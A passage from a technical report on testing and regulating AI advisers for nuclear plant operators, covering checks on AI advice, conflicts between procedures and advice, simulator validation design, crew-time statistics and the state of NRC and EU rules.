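|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Six scripted actions: two accepted and four deliberately invalid ones rejected | No operators | None |
| Han and colleagues | Two disturbances, ten runs each; all 20 succeeded, with no action before approval | Someone created the disturbances and approved the plans, but there was no trial with a group of operators | None |
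| Kim and colleagues | Three constructed cases: one passed both checks, and each check stopped one of the others | None reported | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reactor shutdown test procedures on a full simulator | Three graduate students according to the method, six participants according to the discussion | Under 150 seconds for part of the risk estimate |

These tests show that the software can run, but not how often it would catch bad advice or whether crews would act sooner with it. Han and colleagues repeated two disturbances with a model set to vary its answers as little as possible, so their 20 successes are closer to two independent cases than to 20. Han and colleagues also suggest that the workflow reduces response time, but they did not measure this. Xiao and colleagues state in their abstract that their system can restrict unsafe recommendations, but their results include no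 case in which it did.

### What the check costs in time

A computer can compare a valve setting with fixed limits almost instantly, but a language model needs longer to assess a situation. Xiao and colleagues describe 150 seconds as real time, which is accurate only if the operator can wait that long.

In the illustrative budget from earlier sections, correct advice cuts the average time required from 13 minutes to 11. If crews had to wait 150 seconds for the check, the average would rise to 13.5 minutes. Even if the advice was always right, 3.6 per cent of crews would finish too late, compared with 2.6 per cent without AI. The delay would matter less if the software did the slow part while the crew was still working on earlier steps. Xiao and colleagues name shorter delays as a goal for future work.

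A quick check could be worthwhile. Suppose it takes five seconds and stops half of the wrong recommendations, and the crews work as they would without an adviser whenever it stops one. Late finishes would fall from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent. They would still fall to 2.2 per cent if the check also stopped a tenth of the correct recommendations, so a fast check can be fairly strict and still help.

The check may stop fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, though. If an adviser confuses two steam generators, its instructions for isolating the healthy one could still follow E-3 perfectly. To catch this error, the check would also have to compare the diagnosis with the instrument readings.

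The plant can also change after the check. Kim and colleagues note that a plan that was valid when the software wrote it may be invalid by the time execution begins. Hildebrandt's remedy is to warn the crew when an answer is out of date. The software could repeat quick checks just before the operator acts. Rewriting a plan takes longer, because the operator has to read and approve it again.

### When the procedure does not fit the event

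Several procedures can apply at once during a real event. One may require a pump to run while another requires the crew to stop it, so advice that agrees with the first will contradict the second. The checker therefore needs a list of the procedures in use and their order of priority. Engineers can look for conflicts beforehand, but a plant with 100 abnormal operating procedures has 4,950 possible pairs, so they would probably have to start with the most likely pairs.

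Using several AI assistants can add conflicts. In Hildebrandt's example, one discussion assumes a pump is available while another has established that it is not. Each may reach a sensible conclusion from its own information. Hildebrandt proposes that the assistants compare their assessments of the plant at regular intervals, and that the display show any disagreement instead of hiding it in a summary.

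A harder problem arises when the procedure is wrong and the AI is right. At Palo Verde, a strict checker would have rejected the correct diagnosis because the diagnostic chart gave a different result. If it had also hidden the rejected advice, the crew would have lost a clue that the chart did not fit the event.

There are still good reasons to follow the procedure. The people who wrote it had time to analyse the accident and test the steps, whereas a crew in the middle of an event cannot easily tell a good suggestion from a bad one. A shared procedure also lets operators in the control room and in the plant anticipate one another's actions. The time required in the safety analysis is based on the procedure's steps, so a crew that departs from them may no longer know how much time it needs.

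The odds usually favour the procedure too. Suppose that the procedure is right in 99 per cent of events and the adviser in 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In the cases where exactly one of them is right, the adviser is right only about 16 per cent of the time:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

A crew that always sided with this adviser would choose wrongly in about five out of six such disagreements, even though the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time overall.

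The best argument for allowing departures from procedures is that no set of procedures can cover every combination of faults. In an unusual event, the procedure might be right only 80 per cent of the time and the adviser 90 per cent, in which case the adviser would be right in about 69 per cent of the disagreements between them. But a model trained on familiar events may also do badly in unusual ones, and the crew may not realise until late that the event is unusual.

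On balance, an adviser should have more freedom to question the diagnosis than to recommend actions outside the procedure. At Palo Verde, it would only have needed to remind the crew of the earlier radiation alarm. The crew could have confirmed the alarm in the record and reconsidered the diagnosis, if the rules had allowed that. If the AI repeatedly finds a better response in simulated events, the plant can test it and revise the procedure, so that a crew does not have to make the choice under pressure.

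### Which instruction wins

Crews can still receive two contradictory instructions, and they may have very little time to choose between them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructs the last minute before the collision in its official report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

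Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet and carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The air traffic controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
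| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
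| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster, but the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, and his radar picture did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

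The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either plan could have worked by itself. By the time of the collision, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, slightly more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet, so the Boeing would probably have passed safely above if it had stayed level. TCAS was designed to separate the aircraft if both crews followed it.

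The rules did not clearly settle the conflict between air traffic control and TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described instructions from air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, yet instructed pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual did rank warnings of high ground above TCAS.

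The training guidance did contain a clear rule. ICAO (2002), the United Nations body for civil aviation, pointed out after the accident that it had already told pilots, in guidance of August 1997, to follow TCAS over a contradictory instruction from a controller. But BFU found that ICAO's operating procedures left too much to pilots' own judgement. BFU also blamed the controller's late instruction and inadequate staffing, so the unclear rules were only part of the cause.

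On 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to act urgently to make the priority of TCAS clear in national and airline documents. BFU then recommended that pilots follow TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after its own. ICAO approved amended pilot procedures for use from 2003. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must also tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. ICAO's amended procedure also requires pilots to return promptly to the controller's instructions once the conflict ends.

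In a nuclear control room, the written procedure should normally take priority over the AI's advice. In aviation, the collision-avoidance system TCAS should take priority over the controller because it coordinates both aircraft and has more current information, and because pilots have no time to discuss the choice. An AI adviser does not necessarily have any of these advantages over a procedure that the whole crew is following.

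Without a rule for conflicting instructions, the crew may follow whichever comes first. BFU believed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. An AI adviser might name a fault within a minute, long before the crew reaches the diagnostic step in the procedure, so its advice would often come first.

For a tube rupture, the plant could give procedures E-0 and E-3 priority over AI advice, while still allowing operators to trip the reactor whenever they judge it necessary. The shift supervisor could order a new diagnosis if the AI flags a reading that the procedure has not accounted for. The display should mark any conflict between the advice and the procedure beside the relevant step, so that the crew does not have to look for it.

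Crews also need to practise the rule. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS in theory and in an aircraft on the ground, but unlike the Boeing's pilots, they had never practised following its instructions in a simulator.

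## Testing operators and AI together in a simulator

A rule about whether the procedure or the adviser takes priority helps only if crews can follow it in the time available. The time estimates an applicant makes on paper are likewise useful only if crews can meet them, so Attachment A of NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016) follows the paper analysis with two rounds of testing. Phase 2 is a preliminary check of the estimated time required, and Phase 3 is a full test with operating crews. Attachment A does not mention AI, but both phases can be extended to cover it.

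### The preliminary check

In Phase 2, a second team uses other methods to try to confirm the time required. It includes operators, plant-system specialists and human-factors experts, but nobody who did the original analysis, since those people are unlikely to spot assumptions they never wrote down. The team can talk through the steps at a table, draw up a timeline, walk through the task at a mock-up of the controls or run a computer model of operator behaviour. It can also time people on a part-task simulator, which reproduces only part of the plant or control room.

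NRC expects two or more methods when crews have less than 30 minutes to spare. The methods should be of different kinds so that they don't share the same bias. If a tabletop exercise gives an estimate of nine minutes and a part-task simulator gives 13, the tabletop participants have probably forgotten something, such as the time it takes to find the right display.

A tabletop exercise is a poor way to check an AI adviser because operators only say what they would do. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert had said beforehand that they would not. At least one of the two methods should therefore give operators real advice, some of it wrong, and measure how long they take to read it, check it and decide.

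The NRC recommends Phase 2 for new designs and complex changes to existing plants, mainly because failing Phase 3 is expensive, as the applicant must then change the design, redo the analysis and repeat the test late in the project. If crews still cannot do the job in time, the applicant should consider automating it.

### The full test and its two pass rules

Phase 3 is integrated system validation, which tests the crew, displays, procedures and training together in real time. It uses a plant-referenced simulator, which copies the control room and behaviour of a particular plant. The simulator must meet an industry standard that also applies to operator training. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026) reports that in April NRC proposed endorsing the standard's 2018 edition for training and licence examinations.

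The test uses the people who would do the job. At an existing plant, every crew takes part, and the licensed operators must hold a current licence for that unit. For a new design that nobody is licensed for yet, the applicant can use people who hold or have held a licence for the same type of reactor. Field operators perform their part on the real equipment or an accurate mock-up, and the test must account for travel, lighting and harsh conditions.

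Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human-factors programmes, the applicant also may not choose as participants members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations or crews picked for their good performance. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test events. Without this training, a crew with an AI adviser may be slow only because it is still learning to use it.

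For each credited action, the crews must pass two rules:

average crew time ≤ estimated time required

each crew's time + margin < time available

Suppose the time available is 20 minutes, the estimate is 13 and the margin is five. Six crews finish in 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12.5, 13.5 and 14.5 minutes. Their average is 12, which is below the estimate, so they pass the first rule. The slowest crew's time plus the margin is 19.5 minutes, which is within the time available, so they pass the second as well. If the slowest crew had taken 16 minutes, the average would still have been only 12.25, but the action would have failed the second rule because 16 plus the margin is 21 minutes.

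The first rule checks whether the paper analysis was realistic. The second prevents fast crews' times from offsetting a slow crew's. An adviser that speeds up most crews but badly delays one could easily pass the first rule and fail the second.

The plant's procedures must also direct the credited action, so an AI adviser that found a quicker response outside the procedures would not help the plant pass.

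### Six versions of one event

The plan below applies the method in Attachment A and NUREG-0711 to an AI adviser, using a tube rupture as the event. Neither document prescribes a set of tests for such an adviser.

| Condition | What happens in the simulator | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The crew has only its usual displays and procedures | Whether crews can finish in time without help |
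| Correct AI | The adviser promptly names the rupture and procedure E-3 | How much time good advice saves |
| Wrong AI | The adviser names a healthy steam generator | How long crews take to notice and recover |
| Late AI | The correct diagnosis arrives when the crew has nearly finished its own | Whether crews wait for the advice or stop to reconsider |
| Needed alarm hidden | The filter keeps the radiation alarm off the main display | Whether crews find the information another way |
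| AI lost midway | The adviser stops working after six minutes | Whether crews can take over the diagnosis |

Several of these conditions have precedents. NRC already wants applicants to test the loss of alarm processing, displays and computerised procedures. It also asks for situations designed to make people err to see whether they recover, and it warns against relying too much on textbook accidents or events that are likely to go well. One of its examples of a hard diagnosis is a tube rupture with failed radiation monitors, much like the harder Halden exercise.

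Higgins and colleagues checked these criteria against adaptive automation. They found that the existing rules for choosing scenarios would cover its failures, but that the rules for measuring performance needed additions. Operators' tasks change when the automation does, and the test should measure whether operators know what the automation is doing. An adviser changes the tasks less, but a test of one should also measure whether operators know what it is doing, since a crew may not realise that an adviser has stopped updating.

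*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework from Idaho National Laboratory for evaluating language models in nuclear work. The framework separates automated tests of the model from evaluations that need people, and includes workflow tests with users before deployment. It identifies the kind of evaluation a developer needs at each stage but leaves the specific methods to future guidance.

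The observers should record when someone first notices the problem and when the crew correctly names the cause, opens the right procedure and completes the last step. They should measure these times from the moment the tube breaks, so that they include any delay from a hidden alarm. They should also log wrong and omitted actions, measure workload and situation awareness, and note how long operators spend using the adviser.

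Whether the crew meets the limit depends only on the completion time, but the other times show where to look for improvements. For example, if the crew diagnoses the problem faster but doesn't finish sooner, the plant may need to change its procedures.

The pass rules need some interpretation when the advice is wrong, because the margin may already include time to recover from it. A crew given wrong advice in the test uses that time during the run, so adding the full margin could count it twice. In the example above, a crew that recovers and finishes in 18 minutes would fail if the applicant added the full five-minute margin, even though the margin was meant to allow for that recovery.

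The applicant could reasonably leave out the part of the margin that covers this error and keep any part that covers other uncertainty. The applicant should agree on this with the regulator before the test, because doing so afterwards would look like an excuse. The test can also show that the margin is too small, for example if it is five minutes but crews take eight minutes longer with wrong advice than without AI.

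### Scheduling the runs

A crew that has just handled a tube rupture will recognise the next one, so it cannot go through all six conditions with the same event. One solution is to use six events of similar difficulty and give each crew a different event in each condition. NRC advises applicants to balance the events and their order across crews, because random assignment works well only with a large number of crews. However, mathematicians have proved that no schedule can fully balance six crews, six events, six conditions and six positions in the order against one another, although this is possible with five or seven of each.

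A bigger problem is that something goes wrong with the AI in four of the five runs that include it. Crews would soon learn to distrust the AI and check all its advice. They would then catch more wrong advice than they would in a plant where the AI was right 95 per cent of the time, so the test would make the AI look safer than it is.

Correct advice must therefore be much more common than failures. To keep wrong advice to one run in ten, the applicant needs nine other runs for each crew. Alternatively, each crew could face only one kind of failure, after using a working adviser in many ordinary training sessions. That would be more realistic but leave very few crews for each kind of failure.

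### The alerts missing from the 737 MAX tests

A failed sensor that misleads an adviser will often set off alarms too, so a crew may get wrong advice when the situation is already confusing. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out this kind of combination, as the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

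Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as far and as fast as MCAS would have. The pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that could set MCAS off, such as a false sensor reading. In a real aircraft, that fault would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall and bring up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

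Pilots faced the whole combination on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the trim was back on shortly before the crash.

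A different crew had experienced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. So the fault was survivable, but the NTSB found that the three crews responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. A fuller simulator test would have covered the situation that the crews later faced, but it might not have exposed the danger, since the test pilots might have coped.

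The rules have only partly changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congress ordered the FAA to review and update its requirements for cockpit human factors. The law also bars the FAA from certifying certain new or amended designs unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. This ban takes effect only after the FAA issues related regulations.

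The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a major revision of the certification rules, deals mainly with failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs. The FAA says it addresses four NTSB recommendations, all older than the 737 MAX crashes. But one of them, from 2014, calls for manufacturers to justify the assumptions in their safety assessments, so the revision covers part of the same problem.

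The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and listed pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics. In December 2025, GAMA published a method for choosing pilots for certification tests (*Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*).

A test of wrong AI advice should simulate the cause as well as the advice. Typing a false diagnosis onto the screen repeats Boeing's shortcut. If the test team makes a sensor fail instead, the crew sees the wrong diagnosis together with the alarms and contradictory readings that the fault would produce. The adviser may give a different answer each time, but the team can record its advice in a trial run and replay it for every crew, with the delay it would have in the plant.

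### What six successful crews can prove

If the true chance of failure is p, and the crews succeed or fail independently, the chance that all n crews succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews, all successful | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
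| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So six successes out of six cannot rule out a failure rate above one in three. The Halden study, large for its field, had 14 crews. Most methods would predict a failure rate of one in a thousand for the simple tube-rupture tasks. To support that rate, an applicant would need almost 3,000 crews without a failure.

Even when a plant has tested every one of its crews, the bound is still some guide to how they will perform next time, because a crew's performance varies and its members change. The plant also has evidence from the crews' past performance.

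Completion times contain more information than a count of successes. The six crews in the earlier example averaged 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1.9 minutes. If crew times follow a normal distribution, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within about 19 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes available. This is a far stronger conclusion than six successes alone would support.

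But if the times follow a lognormal distribution, which NRC staff recommend for crew times, the same calculation gives a little over 21 minutes, and the plant can no longer make that claim. Six results are too few to tell which distribution is right, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about slow crews, the ones that matter most in this test.

It is also hard to show that AI saves time. Suppose the six crews are on average two minutes faster with the adviser, and the saving has a standard deviation of two minutes across crews. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average saving then runs from slightly below zero to about four minutes, so a test of this size could easily fail to detect a real saving of two minutes.

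NRC asks applicants to document both the statistical and the logical grounds for concluding that performance will be acceptable, and to allow for performance varying slightly more in real operation than in the test. It doesn't set a failure rate that the crews must demonstrate. This approach is sensible because no plant could pass on statistics alone, but it makes the conclusion depend mostly on the logical argument, and there is less operating experience to support that argument for AI advice.

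### What can supplement a few crews

Giving each crew more events produces more data, but runs by the same crew are not independent, because a slow crew tends to be slow every time. Six crews with ten events each produce 60 runs. If all of them succeed, the formula gives an upper bound of 5 per cent, assuming the runs are independent. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between runs by the same crew, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 17 per cent. More events also show whether the adviser works on more than one kind of fault.

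Part-task tests can involve many more people. An applicant might show 60 operators a wrong recommendation and find that 12 accept it. The estimated acceptance rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 32 per cent. But an operator alone at a screen has no colleague to point out a mistake and no other work competing for attention, so the rate in a full crew could be lower or higher.

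A human reliability model can combine such results. For example, if the adviser is wrong in 5 per cent of events, crews accept 20 per cent of its wrong recommendations, and half of those crews then finish too late, wrong advice causes a late finish in 0.5 per cent of events (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5). No practical simulator test could measure a rate that low directly. But the result depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and multiplying them assumes that each rate holds in the events it is applied to. Crews may well accept wrong advice more often in confusing events, where the adviser is also most likely to be wrong.

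Some researchers hope to replace part of the crew with software. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three simulated people of different ranks discussed the accident in rounds while the program gave them the historical events. Another language model then scored the conversation for delays, wrong procedures and suppressed objections. The researchers checked whether each run resembled the real accident.

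Of 30 Three Mile Island runs, 23 produced usable scores, and ten of those (43.5 per cent) met all the criteria. For Chernobyl, ten of 19 usable runs passed. Xiao and colleagues also report an average delay of 134.8 minutes before the simulated Three Mile Island crew reached the right diagnosis, against 138 in reality. This close match is less impressive than it looks because the average appears to come from runs that had passed, and passing required a delay between 100 and 170 minutes, a range centred on 135.

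Without correction, the simulated operators tended to question the wrong diagnosis and start recovering sooner than the real crews did. A hidden moderator, also a language model, therefore sent them private corrections to keep their behaviour close to the historical record. A new AI adviser has no such record to guide corrections, so the simulated operators may recover from its bad advice faster than people would. An applicant who relied on them could badly underestimate how much time real operators need.

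Each round of the Three Mile Island simulation also represented about ten minutes, which is much too coarse to detect a saving of two minutes. For now, simulated crews might help a test team think of ways a discussion could go wrong, so that it can try those situations with real operators, but they cannot count towards the number of crews in the formula.

### Crews that expect trouble

Operators in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, whereas in a plant they may go months without a serious event. They may notice a fault sooner in the test than on an ordinary night shift. The NRC acknowledges that participants may try harder because someone is watching, or give the results they think the testers want. It also mentions that a test may lack the usual conflict between production and safety. Tripping a simulated reactor doesn't stop a plant from selling electricity, as tripping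 a real one does.

The Palo Verde crew took about ten minutes to trip the reactor in 1993, compared with one to three minutes for the simulator crews at Halden. The leaks and plants differed, so the comparison proves little, but it is consistent with the worry that crews react faster in a simulator than in a plant. Even a small effect would matter in the six-crew example. If those crews noticed the fault two minutes sooner than they would have in the plant, the slowest crew's realistic time would be 16.5 minutes, and the action would fail once the five-minute margin was added.

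However, expecting trouble mainly shortens the time it takes to notice a fault. Crews still have to read the procedures, reach agreement and operate the equipment, and these steps took most of the time at Halden. The applicant can use plant records to estimate how much longer operators take to notice a fault in a real plant, and add that time to the results. The test team can also include runs in which nothing goes wrong, or begin an event after a long uneventful period. NRC already asks for events in which the workload rises suddenly after a lull.

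Comparing runs with and without AI also removes some of the bias, because the crews are equally alert in both. This measures the benefit of correct advice reasonably well, but not the effect of wrong advice, because operators who suspect a trap check the adviser more carefully. In tests of wrong advice, a crew's failure is therefore stronger evidence than its success. If alert crews follow wrong advice and finish too late, crews in the plant would probably do no better, but if alert crews succeed, plant crews may still fail after months of good advice.

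A plant could get closer to those conditions by installing the adviser in its training simulator well before the formal test and letting crews use it in routine sessions. It could then insert a wrong recommendation, without warning, in a session presented as being about something else. The crews would still know they were in a simulator, but they would have no particular reason to suspect the adviser.

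## Regulators' requirements and keeping the demonstration valid

A simulator test covers only the crews, displays, procedures and software used in it. Within a few years, a plant may have replaced some of its operators, revised its procedures and retrained its AI. Regulators require plants to control such changes, but they wrote those requirements for equipment and procedures that stay the same until someone deliberately alters them.

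### What binds a US plant and what is only advice

A US plant must obey the NRC's regulations and the conditions of its own licence. The regulations require a control room that reflects up-to-date human-factors principles, and formal control of designs, procedures and documents. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2023 that the regulations do not explicitly address AI. However, AI needs a digital platform, which must meet the existing requirements for a plant's instruments and controls.

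The method for demonstrating credited manual actions is guidance. Under NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016), an applicant may use another method but must identify the differences and explain how the alternative satisfies the regulations. However, NRC can make the full simulator test binding by making it a condition of a plant's licence.

### The search for gaps

In June 2023, the NRC began to check whether its regulations and guides could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis for the NRC and reported in October 2024. For each guide, it considered whether AI could do any of the work described, whether the wording allowed that, and whether a reviewer would know how to evaluate the result. It found potential gaps in 71 of more than 500 guides. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight kinds of gap.

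| Kind of gap | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does something AI could do |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Tests before and during startup | The test programme may leave out AI systems |
| Habitable control rooms | The guide protects people, but an autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment |
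| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do the routine checks |
| Safety software | The guide suits AI in general but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves for certified professionals some tasks that AI could support |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should still train for and when AI should hand control back to them |

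The institute found few outright conflicts, because most regulations specify that an action must be completed, not who must complete it. An AI adviser is even less likely to conflict with the wording, since a person still takes the action. But that person now checks a diagnosis instead of making one, and a reviewer who looks only for conflicts with the text would miss this change.

The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. Testing for rare events would help with alarm filters, which are most likely to hide a needed alarm in an unfamiliar event. The four subjects do not include how long operators take to act.

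An NRC working group then considered nine options, which Dennis (2025) presented that September in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It was less keen on revising the existing guides one by one, relying on general AI standards, writing new regulations or leaving everything as it was. It recommended that each subject area choose its own form of guidance, starting with areas where AI will affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity.

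NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, but the term covers the same technologies. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page last updated in November, lists a steering committee, a public workshop and a strategic plan among the agency's accomplishments, but no regulatory guide for AI.

In February 2026, NRC published a report on how closely to review condition monitoring, which looks for signs that equipment is wearing out or failing. The level of scrutiny would depend on the equipment's importance to safety, what the monitoring does, what happens if it fails and how proven the technology is (NRC, 2026). By the last three factors, an AI adviser that diagnoses tube ruptures would deserve close review, because it is new and could prompt a wrong action. But these factors describe the equipment and the software, so the crew's response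 needs a separate assessment.

The NRC has also rehearsed a review with two national laboratories. Argonne prepared a mock application for software that diagnoses faults in a liquid-sodium purification system, and Sandia developed the framework for evaluating it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) reports that the reviewers asked, among other things, how the plant would decide that the software needed recalibrating and how it would fit with standard maintenance procedures. The evaluation also covered the risk of people trusting the software too much.

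Vilim and colleagues conclude that the accuracy an AI system needs should be derived from its effect on safety, but they leave the derivation for future work. In the illustrative time budget, the accuracy an adviser needed depended on how much time crews had, which supports their conclusion. The laboratories and NRC presented a draft of the full report in March 2026, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

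### Who requires proof of timely action?

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They describe these principles as neither requirements nor guidance. One of their examples is an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. No specific standard exists for such a system, so a regulator could reasonably expect the plant to find the most suitable existing standards, identify where they do not fit and control the remaining risk.

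The three regulators come closest to addressing time when they sort AI systems by autonomy and by the consequences of failure. In their most demanding category, people may be able to check the AI's output, but not within a reasonable time. By that definition, the same AI adviser could belong in different categories in different events, because a crew can check a diagnosis in 20 minutes but probably not in two. The regulators do not propose a way to measure whether people have enough time.

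Companies at the NRC's September 2024 workshop called for regulatory "sandboxes" in which they could work through AI's problems with the regulator (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project, which produced the mock safety case for anomaly detection, is an exercise of this kind. Its participants concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough when a failure could seriously affect safety, and that the plant must keep its other layers of protection (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, a summary of the project's first report).

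Practical suggestions in Nuclear News include checking AI output against fixed rules or physical models, and preventing the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. Both would make wrong advice less likely. The summary's priorities for future work include standards for verifying AI and better training for its users, but not measuring how quickly users respond.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

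These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Safety components covered by EU product law have until 2 August 2028. Annex III's entry for electricity supply covers only safety components, so a plant might argue that advice nobody has to follow does not qualify.

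| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it call for proof that people act within a time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's Attachment A | Guidance, which can become a licence condition | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
| Southwest Research Institute's gap analysis | Research report | No |
| Three regulators' principles | Neither requirement nor guidance | No, although they consider whether people have time to check |
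| RegLab's first report | Recommendations | Not among its listed priorities |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but its duties start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | No, only that oversight is effective |

Only the oldest document in the table requires a measured time. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which could reasonably include being quick enough, but the law sets no time limit and no test. An operator who has the power to override a mistake can still be too late, for example by taking ten minutes to find and override it when the action was due within eight.

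### When a plant can make a change without asking

A US plant may change its equipment and procedures without prior NRC approval if the change passes the tests in regulation 10 CFR 50.59. The plant's own engineers apply those tests, so their judgment can affect whether NRC reviews an AI adviser before crews use it.

The engineers first screen the change by considering whether it could adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety analysis report, or the way that people or equipment perform the function. If it could not, the plant can make the change. Otherwise, the engineers evaluate it against eight criteria, which include whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction, and whether it would make a new type of accident possible. The plant must apply for a licence amendment if the change meets any of the criteria or affects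 the technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence.

The NRC refers plants to an industry guide, NEI 96-07, for the details. Under the guide, a plant can justify a new or modified credited action without prior approval if its procedures and training cover the action, operators can demonstrably complete it in time under the expected workload, and the evaluation allows for recovery from credible errors. The guide's appendix on digital equipment lists a longer response time as one of the harmful effects a new display can have on operators' work.

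The NRC reviews the human factors of a modification if it could affect safety and changes people's roles or tasks, the sequence or timing of actions, or the overall workload. The usual example is replacing an automatic action with a manual one. An AI adviser leaves the action manual but changes the sequence by adding advice that the crew has to check. An alarm filter changes the workload by design.

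Engineers should examine whether an AI adviser could change the time or reliability of a credited operator action, even if the safety analysis does not rely on the adviser and the crew is free to ignore it. For example, if the analysis assumes that operators isolate a steam generator within 13 minutes, and an optional adviser raises their time to 15, the assumption is wrong.

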